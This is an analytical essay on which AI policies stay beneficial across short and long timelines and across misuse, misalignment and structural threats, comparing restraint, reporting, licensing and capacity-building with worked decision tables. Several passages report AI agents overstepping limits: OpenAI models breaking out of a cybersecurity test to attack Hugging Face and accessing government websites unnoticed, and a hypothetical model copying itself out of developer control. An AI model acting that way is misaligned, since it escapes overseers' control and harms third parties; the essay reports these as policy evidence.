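# Which AI policies remain beneficial across very different timelines and threat models

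## What it means for an AI policy to be robust

A robust policy does reasonably well in every plausible scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence without knowing how soon it will change society on a very large scale or what kind of harm it is most likely to do, and both affect how well almost any rule will work. A licensing scheme that would prevent a disaster in one scenario might do little in another except raise costs and protect the largest companies from competition.

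Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and a timeline is the time until it arrives. A timeline is short if transformative AI arrives within about five years, and long if it takes more than about fifteen. A threat model is an account of how AI would cause serious harm, including who or what would cause it and through which steps. Policy debates mostly focus on three threat models. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. In misalignment, AI systems cause harm by pursuing aims their developers and users did not intend. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, jobs or the distribution of power, without any one bad actor or faulty system.

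### Six cases

Two timelines and three threats make six cases.

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Attackers get expert help with hacking or pathogens before hospitals, utilities and laboratories have improved their defences. | Defenders have years to prepare, but cheap copies of dangerous models also have years to reach more people. |
| Misalignment | Developers hand AI research over to AI systems whose aims nobody has managed to check. | Researchers have time to study faulty systems, while institutions come to depend on them. |
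| Structural risk | Jobs vanish, or a few companies or officials gain decisive power, faster than legislatures can react. | Wages, market shares and political influence drift over a generation, and no single moment calls for a response. |

Any AI timeline is compatible with any threat. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a system could do a great deal of economically valuable work and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that makes misalignment dangerous. A short timeline therefore does not imply misalignment. They also note that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could arrive well before AI reaches human level in general. Misuse could therefore be a threat even if human-level AI is a long way off.

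The boundaries between the six cases are blurry in practice. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives examples that fit no single case, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Transformative AI could also arrive in eight or ten years, which is neither a short nor a long timeline. The six cases work best as extremes for testing a policy. A policy that holds up in all six will probably hold up in between, though this isn't guaranteed.

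### How far apart the forecasts are

Sarma and colleagues compared expert surveys, crowd forecasts, models that project from computing power, and extrapolations of test results. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, has since given a much nearer date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By that they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table lists their date alongside those Sarma and colleagues collected.

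| Forecasters | Target | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers in the same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Some leaders of frontier AI companies, early 2026 | AGI | One to four years away |
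| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Some of this spread arises because the forecasts answer different questions. The two survey answers differ by 69 years even though their targets sound nearly alike, and Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside one company; then it reaches widely used products; then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Transformative AI, as defined above,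 belongs to the last stage, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself mean that the timeline is short.

Definitions do not fully explain the disagreement over timelines. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions, and they sort these people into three camps. The first expects more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The second thinks current methods lack something important, such as causal understanding, and puts AGI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. The third, the economic sceptics, may accept early dates for the technology but expects factories, regulators and organisations to absorb it slowly, delaying economic transformation until the 2040s or after.

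Forecasts from all the methods have moved earlier. The survey median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. The survey figures are three years old, and researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

One reason is the record of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later data pointed to a faster pace. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,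 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Reaching a year of full-time work, some 2,000 hours, would take between eight and nine more doublings. Counted from December 2025, that would take about three years at the faster pace and about five at the slower one, or until around the end of 2030. Both dates are less than five years from now, so both timelines count as short.

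The trend held up in at least one outside check. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

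There is more disagreement about how well horizons on test tasks predict performance in ordinary work. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay short timelines by only some twenty months if each doubling takes four. Naam's finding about growth is more damaging to the short-timeline view, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to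 October than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will be much longer than twenty months.

The forecast of 2027 relies most heavily on a different source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the forecasters' own model runs had put the chance of an acceleration of that size below 4%. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also describes much of the redacted material as open to several interpretations.

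In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who has modelled how AI might speed up its own development, draws two conclusions from the same assessment. He is fairly sure that AI will take over AI research sooner than he previously expected, but less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

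People who predict early dates have better track records, at least over short spans. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (the generalists with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen, or one to three times as long. Applying the same factor to their forecast of AGI in "one to four years" gives one to twelve years, though an adjustment based on six-month claims may not hold for longer ones.

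This evidence is strong enough that governments should plan for short timelines. They have weaker but real grounds to consider long ones too, because the strongest evidence of rapid progress is about tasks with checkable answers and work inside AI companies, and transforming a whole society depends on much more than that.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Policymakers face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, on how their actions lead to outcomes, or on how to value those outcomes. An insurer is in a better position, because it knows roughly how many houses will burn even though it does not know which ones. AI policy is made under deep uncertainty. There are at least forecasts of AI timelines to debate, but there is very little support for estimates of how a given rule would change the odds of catastrophe.

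Policymakers usually make a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. Mengesha argues that under deep uncertainty, either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they settle on a forecast and their plan fails when events depart from it. A timetable for regulation built on the AI Futures Project's August forecasts would have needed rewriting by November. In 2024 wargames about AGI cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

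Military planners have long prepared for events without first agreeing on how likely they are. For a war over Taiwan, they ask whether it is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasts used in the same way, to supply scenarios to prepare for rather than a date to optimise around. They also sort policies by how much each depends on the timeline.

Robust Decision Making is a formal version of this habit, developed for planning under deep uncertainty. It has four steps:

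1. List the candidate policies and decide what counts as success.
2. Run each policy through many scenarios, often hundreds, that vary the assumptions people disagree about.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to remove or soften those failures, and run them again.

To test a rule that obliges developers to report large training runs to a government office, an analyst would vary the date of transformative AI, the threat, the share of companies that comply and the amount of computing power that a dangerous model needs. The rule might do well in almost all scenarios except those where training runs too small to report produce dangerous models. The analyst could then add a second reporting condition based on what a model can do, and test the rule again. The results show where each policy fails, and people can use them even if they disagree about how likely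 each scenario is.

The method is much weaker for AI laws than for reservoirs, because engineers have tested models of rainfall and flow, but nobody has a comparable model for estimating how many disasters an AI law would prevent. The scores in any such exercise are therefore mostly judgement, and whoever picks the scenarios strongly influences the result. Mengesha's own proposal needs less modelling. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in each. They could share these plans even if they disagreed about how likely a crisis was.

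### Four tests of robustness

Once the scenarios have been chosen and every policy has a score in each, there are four common tests for deciding which policy is best.

- Never harmful: a policy passes if it leaves people no worse off in any scenario than they would have been without it. A policy that fails this test backfires somewhere.
- Maximin: find each policy's worst score, and choose the policy whose worst score is highest.
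- Smallest maximum regret: regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Find each policy's largest regret, and choose the policy for which it is smallest.
- Highest expected value: multiply each score by the probability of its scenario, add up the results, and choose the highest total.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. It compares three policies (a duty to report, strict licensing, and no new rule) in three of the six cases. Scores measure the change from having no new rule. They are not estimates of the effects of real reporting or licensing laws.

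| Policy | Short, misalignment | Short, misuse | Long, structural risk | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Strict licensing | 9 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 5 |
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Licensing does the most good in the two worlds with short timelines. It fails the "never harmful" test because it does harm in the long-timeline world, perhaps by protecting a few established companies for decades. Reporting and no new rule both pass, but reporting scores higher in every column. Reporting is also the best choice under maximin, since its worst score is 1, compared with 0 for no new rule and −4 for licensing.

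Ranking the policies by their largest regret reverses the order. In the misalignment world, reporting scores 3 and licensing scores 9, so reporting has a regret of 6. Licensing has no regret in either short world because no other policy scores higher there. In the long world, it scores −4 and reporting scores 1, so its regret is 5. Licensing therefore ranks first.

If p is the probability of the long world and the two short worlds are equally likely, the expected value of reporting is 2.5 × (1 − p) + p, or 2.5 − 1.5p. The expected value of licensing is 6.5 × (1 − p) − 4p, or 6.5 − 10.5p. The two are equal when p is 4/9, about 44%, and reporting is better when p is higher than that. This break-even point also depends on the threat. It rises to about 55% if all the short-timeline probability is assigned to misalignment, and falls to about 29% if it is all assigned to misuse.

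On the same table of scores, reporting is the robust choice by two tests and licensing is by a third, while the fourth can favor either policy. Two officials could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which policy is robust.

None of the tests is safe to use alone. "Never harmful" is biased towards weak measures, since almost any rule strong enough to prevent a catastrophe will do some harm in a world where no catastrophe was coming. Regret depends on which options are on the list. Adding a competition policy that scores 0, 0 and 3 raises licensing's regret in the long world from 5 to 7, while reporting's largest regret stays at 6. Reporting then ranks first, even though the test ranks the added policy below both. Expected value requires probabilities, which are in dispute under deep uncertainty. A crossing point eases this problem somewhat, because people only need to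 agree on whether the probability of the long world is above or below 44%.

Maximin's choice also depends on whether the scores measure changes or final outcomes. The table records changes from a baseline of no new rule. Suppose instead that it recorded how well off people end up, and that with no new rule they end up at −100 in the misalignment world, −50 in the misuse world and −10 in the long one. Reporting then gives −97, −48 and −9, and licensing gives −91, −46 and −14. Maximin now selects licensing, because its worst outcome is −91, compared with −97 for reporting. The regrets and the 44% stay the same. Some writers on AI law can therefore use maximin to argue for strict rules, even though the same test applied to changes favours mild ones.

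The last step of Robust Decision Making, revision, can sometimes reduce the conflict. Imagine a law that sets up licensing but leaves it dormant until a trigger occurs, which is an observable event agreed on in advance to start a stronger response. Say the law scores 7 and 3 in the short worlds, a little below immediate licensing because it starts later, and 0 in the long world, where the trigger does not occur for many years. It does no harm in any world, and its largest regret is 2. If the two short worlds are equally likely, it also has the highest expected value of the four policies when the long world's probability is between about 27% and 71%. Reporting still ranks above it only under maximin applied to changes, by 1 to 0.

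The result then depends on whether the trigger works in time. If it comes so late that the law scores just 2 and 1 in the short-timeline worlds, plain reporting is better in all three worlds. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers and suggest, as one example, the point when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. They warn that under the shortest timelines there may be very little time to adjust policy to new evidence. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from five hours in December 2025 to two working weeks by about the spring of 2027.

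## The case for holding back on new rules

One policy that might be robust is to add very little to existing law until someone has shown a specific harm. In the invented scores above, "no new rule" scored zero in every world because it was the baseline. People who favour restraint think such tables make new rules look better than they are, because the scores include the benefits a regulator hopes for but mostly omit the drawbacks that appear ten years later.

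The American writers Adam Thierer and Dean Ball both argue for holding back on new rules, Thierer more strongly. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and calls his view "permissionless innovation". Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI. He takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Thierer does, and favours steps that governments are unlikely to regret.

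### Thierer's default and Ball's "no regrets"

In a statement for the Mercatus Center, Thierer calls permissionless innovation the "superior default regime". His claim is mainly about the burden of proof. Whoever wants a restriction must first show the harm, whereas a strict precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they may use it. He told the Manhattan Institute that innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty". Contract law, property law and the courts stay in place, so anyone injured by an AI product can still sue.

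Thierer allows exceptions, and thinks precaution is easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, but calls bans and pauses largely futile because rival powers will not agree to them. He also urged Congress, in testimony to a House subcommittee, to "act promptly" on a national framework, because he sees the spread of state AI laws as a threat to American developers.

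In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. His caution about new rules comes from not knowing what form it will take. In his 2025 essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, he explains that he needs much more confidence in a prediction to recommend a costly law than to act on it in his own life. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, because he was too unsure about when the danger would come and what it would look like. But he said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, a model that did this, and a year later Ball supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

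In the meantime, Ball wants governments to take steps that are useful however AI develops, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request. When critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices, he replied that this was exactly the right posture. "No regrets" in this sense is close to the "never harmful" test. It has little to do with the test of smallest maximum regret, on which strict licensing beat mild reporting in the invented example.

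### Why waiting might be the safer default

The argument starts from the premise that regulators are bad at predicting technology. Ball told Wiblin that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will end up more like utilities or Standard Oil, and these call for very different laws. A legislature that guesses now might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. SB 1047 would have written computing-power thresholds into law, and Ball says they were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

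Wrong guesses would matter less if legislatures corrected them quickly, but Ball calls regulation "inherently path dependent" and expects the vast majority of today's statutes to be in force in 2030. This is plausible because once a rule exists, an agency has staff to enforce it, companies have paid to comply with it, and some of them would rather keep it than face new competitors. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, would remove part of the problem, so Ball's argument is stronger against permanent licensing than against a three-year duty to report.

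Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20% from one with sales of $10 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. *Permissionless Innovation or Precautionary Principle* (2016) makes the more general claim that precautionary rules raise barriers to entry. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that a growing patchwork of state laws will burden smaller providers of AI applications and put open-source AI at risk. The effect largely disappears if a rule covers only the biggest developers, although such a rule may discourage others from growing past the cut-off.

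Finally, nobody counts the innovations that a rule prevents. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and can sue, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. Ball predicts that AI will speed up drug discovery within a few years, but that Americans will not benefit at first because of record backlogs at the Food and Drug Administration. But this argument applies just as well in reverse. Nobody can count the victims of a disaster that a rule prevented, so people who dislike a successful safety rule can always say that it was unnecessary.

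### Home taping and nuclear power

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses two precedents that come up in this debate. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up expertise and legal powers before regulating, so they do not advocate pure restraint. But they share the view that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology.

Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress was worried about perfect digital copies of music, so it required digital recorders to block copies of copies and imposed a levy on recorders and blank media. People soon began copying music on personal computers instead, which the Act did not cover. Winter and Bullock say this made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, and they contrast it with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet.

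The Act is good evidence that legislators can misjudge where a technology is going, even a few years ahead. It is also still law, which fits the claim about repeal. It supports the rest of the argument much less, because digital music flourished anyway. The Act failed mostly by being irrelevant, which did fairly little harm. One failure and one success, both chosen in hindsight, are also weak evidence of how well early regulation works on average.

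Nuclear power is a more serious case. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably deprived society of a great deal of cheap, clean energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear plants would have prevented. If that is even roughly right, it is a striking example of uncounted losses, because nobody attributes deaths from coal smoke to the nuclear regulator.

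It is less clear how much of the loss was due to regulation. American utilities also canceled reactors because of high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand. Lighter rules might have caused more accidents, and any deaths from those would have to be subtracted from the total. American regulators also tightened their requirements after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so nuclear power is partly an example of how governments react to a scare, which is a reason to prepare early. Winter and Bullock add that the same physics produced the bomb, and almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy one. The precedent therefore supports holding back on new rules for AI whose dangers are like a power plant's, but it is evidence against holding back when the dangers are more like those of a weapon.

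### How restraint does in the six cases

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Weak. Prosecutors act after an attack, and defenders have had little time to prepare. | Mixed. Defenders learn from small attacks, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. |
| Misalignment | Weakest. A single failure could be permanent. | Fairly good at first, while researchers find out what needs regulating. Worse as institutions come to depend on faulty systems. |
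| Structural risk | Divided. Officials gain no new powers to abuse, but companies may gain decisive power before courts can act. | Strongest. Bad rules have decades to do damage, and slow harms leave time to respond. |

Holding back on new rules works best when the timeline is long and the main danger is a government with too much power. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, explains why AI could worsen that danger. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, rulers may no longer need most people's consent. A law that lets officials decide who may use advanced AI would add to their power. Over twenty years, several governments would inherit that law, probably including some that the legislators who passed it would never have trusted.

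Holding back on new rules does not by itself limit private power, however. Ball told Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem". His tentative answer is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they spread the technology more widely. He admits that he may be wrong, and a government would find these models the hardest to take back if they turned out to help people make weapons.

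The argument is weakest where harm is sudden and irreversible. Dealing with problems as they arise works only if people survive the first one and can undo the damage. Suppose a rule imposes a burden of 1 unit a year and lasts ten years before it is repealed, for a total of 10. If the rule guards against a harm of 20 units, it has to lower the chance of that harm by 50 percentage points to break even. If the harm is 1,000 units, one percentage point is enough. It is therefore sensible to demand strong proof that a rule works when the harm is small, but reckless when the harm is this large.

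Defenders of restraint answer that the benefits of AI may be just as large. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so delaying it could also lead to an irreversible loss. That is a fair objection to halting development, but it has little force against rules that impose little burden and hardly delay anything.

The case for waiting requires that small failures give warning before a catastrophe, and that somebody notices them. An incident in July 2026 gave such a warning, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Another incident was missed at first. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*,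 reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also accessed US government websites in the middle of the year, which the company had initially failed to notice.

### What waiting assumes

People who favour restraint are also betting on a particular scenario. Winter and Bullock argue that support for a hands-off approach usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. That criticism does not apply to Ball, who is betting that clear evidence of danger will arrive early enough for governments to act on it. He came to support SB 53 about a year after o1 appeared. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A reader who replied to Ball's essay also objected that Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so by the time he is sure which law is wise, legislators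 may no longer be able to pass it.

Waiting may also lead to harsher rules later. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government could regulate clumsily and too severely once it realises what is happening, and events in the United States partly support them. In *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026, Ball recalls that a draft executive order seven months earlier had dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June the administration had set up a nominally voluntary testing programme and had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Ball says nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes a similar improvised intervention, over Anthropic's Mythos model, to the absence of actual regulation. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute,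 by contrast, objected to the government's escalating intervention in Anthropic's case, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

Ball thinks AI progress, not anyone's rhetoric, forced the administration to act. If so, earlier legislation would not have prevented government involvement, but it might have made it more predictable.

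The response to the July attack was much softer. On 29 September, Görgen reports, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Voters seem to want more. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. But Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Unprepared governments therefore seem more erratic than reliably harsh. A crisis can also make useful agreements possible, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) presents one as perhaps the only route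 to rapid progress on global rules.

### Thierer and Ball since the agent incidents

Thierer has continued to oppose new controls. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an indefinite pause on AI development, a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They also noted that Sanders had earlier proposed funding public programmes from AI profits, which a pause would shrink. Thierer's November forecast for the new Congress covers chatbots, deepfakes, robots and data centres but does not mention the agent incidents.

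Ball had moved some way towards regulation before July. His June essay proposed that independent bodies, perhaps licensed by the government, audit the leading AI companies. He conceded that at first they would mostly check whether each company followed its own safety plan, because nobody yet knows how to write a really good standard. He was due to start at OpenAI on 6 July, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). His later statements therefore come from an employee of the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face, though he says the views are his own.

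In August Ball wrote that the attack showed AI agents acting beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not foreseen. He accepted that a "small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, though he wants to keep that action as narrow as possible. He still ranked concentration of power as the largest long-run danger. By October he was more worried about the near term. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him predicting worse incidents and saying that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis". In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects the emergencies to overlap, with perhaps a new one every month. If he is right, governments that wait for clear evidence will often write their rules during an emergency, with little time to check whether they will regret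 them.

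## The case for building government capacity before regulating

If officials will have to write AI rules during emergencies, as Ball expects, they could at least prepare beforehand. Winter and Bullock want governments to put off most new restrictions and use the time to hire experts, collect information and draft legal powers that they may never need. They call this strategy "radical optionality", where optionality means being able to choose among responses later, when people know more. They doubt that a government can wait until the danger is obvious to start learning about AI.

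### Four assumptions

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what harm it might cause or which policies would work best.
3. A technology with such important military and civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

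Recent forecasts leave little doubt about the first assumption, and the second is hard to dispute. The third rules out pure restraint. The fourth is the main reason to start now, but it also limits what the strategy can achieve. If the institutions take three years to build, a government that started in January 2027 would be ready in January 2030. On METR's faster trend, models would be completing year-long tasks about a year before that, and on its slower trend about a year after. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks steps like these are not enough.

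Winter and Bullock argue that people with very different expectations should still support the strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over AI development in a crash programme. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to prevent that kind of centralisation. A crash programme would go better with experienced officials in charge, and a government with other good options would be less likely to launch one. If AI progress stalls, most of the preparation will be unnecessary, but the loss will mainly be money.

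### Small burdens and very large budgets

They say the measures they recommend would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies asked for changes, but none objected to the basic idea.

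This is good evidence about reporting but weaker evidence about the rest of the list. Audits take more of a company's time than reporting does, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, and strict security can slow researchers down by limiting what they may see. In announcing the essay, Winter and Bullock concede that some safety measures hold back innovation, and claim only that a useful group of measures does not.

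The "radical" part is that they want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the other 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of doing any good would break even against a $10 trillion catastrophe if, when it works, it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, so the general point holds, but the "thousand times" does not follow. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain and a working programme always prevented it, the expected return would be 500 to one. A higher return would require larger stakes, such as human extinction, or a cheaper programme.

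The calculation also assumes that a failed programme does no harm. If a programme had a 5% chance of preventing a disaster and a 5% chance of causing an equally bad one, for instance by giving a future government a power it abuses, its expected benefit would be zero. Political capital is also much scarcer than money. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

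No government is close to spending at this level. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, gets roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but even its budget falls far short.

### Reporting now, licensing if a trigger fires

The invented example in the first section included a licensing law that took effect only after a trigger occurred. The example assumed that the trigger always worked, though slightly late. A more cautious version would adopt reporting requirements now and bring licensing into force only if the trigger occurs.

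Suppose the trigger fires in time in half the dangerous cases and never fires by mistake. In the misalignment world, the policy gets licensing's score of 9 half the time and reporting's score of 3 the other half, for an average of 6. The same calculation gives 3 in the misuse world. In the long world, the trigger does not fire, so the policy scores 1, the same as reporting alone.

| Policy | Short, misalignment | Short, misuse | Long, structural risk | Worst score | Largest regret |
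| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting now, licensing if triggered | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reporting only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Strict licensing now | 9 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 5 |

The combined policy never does harm, has the same worst score as reporting alone, and has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies. If the two short worlds are equally likely, as before, its expected value is higher than that of immediate licensing when the probability of the long world is above about 29%, compared with 44% for reporting alone.

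If q is the share of dangerous cases that the trigger catches in time, the policy scores 3 + 6q in the misalignment world and 2 + 2q in the misuse world, and its largest regret is 6 × (1 − q). Catching one in six of these cases in time is enough to match immediate licensing on regret. If the response always comes too late, q is zero and the policy gains nothing over reporting alone, but it also leaves people no worse off, which is an advantage over the dormant law in the first section.

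Each false alarm in the long world lowers the policy's score from 1 to −4. If the trigger fires by mistake one time in five there, the average score falls to 0, and any higher rate of mistakes makes the policy harmful on average.

The case for the strategy therefore depends on catching more dangers in time without many false alarms. Most of the measures on Winter and Bullock's list could help with that.

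### How preparation saves time

Expert staff are the most flexible investment. A team of good engineers can switch from countering biological weapons to countering runaway AI agents within weeks, whereas a legal limit written for the first problem does nothing about the second. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important factor, and want governments to employ more talent than current laws require to have staff to spare in a crisis.

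The obstacle is partly pay. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, mentions Meta's ten-figure offers to top AI researchers. No civil service can match those, so the two authors also suggest faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of outside experts that the US government could call up in an emergency. Many reservists would presumably work for the companies that caused the emergency, so the corps would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Governments also lose people such as Ball. In Europe, the more immediate danger is having rules without the expert staff to enforce them. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will lead to this.

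Setting up secure information-sharing in advance also saves time in an emergency. If a security agency learns that a model can help design a pathogen, it needs to warn health officials, who may not have clearance to read the warning. Setting up clearances and encrypted channels takes months, and officials who have never used them make mistakes. Winter and Bullock want governments to start sharing information regularly, both internally and with allies, before anyone urgently needs it. British and American testers already do some of this when they examine models together before release. An informed government can also respond more narrowly, for example by restricting one model instead of the whole industry.

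Lab security preserves the option of delaying a model's release. A government might want a company to hold back a dangerous model for six months while hospitals and utilities fix their software, but the delay works only if nobody has stolen the model's weights (its trained parameters). One proposal is to set detailed voluntary standards for physical and computer security, which companies would have to meet to win federal grants and contracts. The Defense Department already uses a similar scheme for its suppliers. The standards would have little effect on a company that doesn't want government money.

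Congress may take years to pass a licensing law if it starts drafting only after a disaster. If it has already passed a conditional law, an agency can start enforcing it as soon as the trigger is met. But the trigger has to keep up with the technology. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, so a licensing law with a $100 million trigger would probably have missed it.

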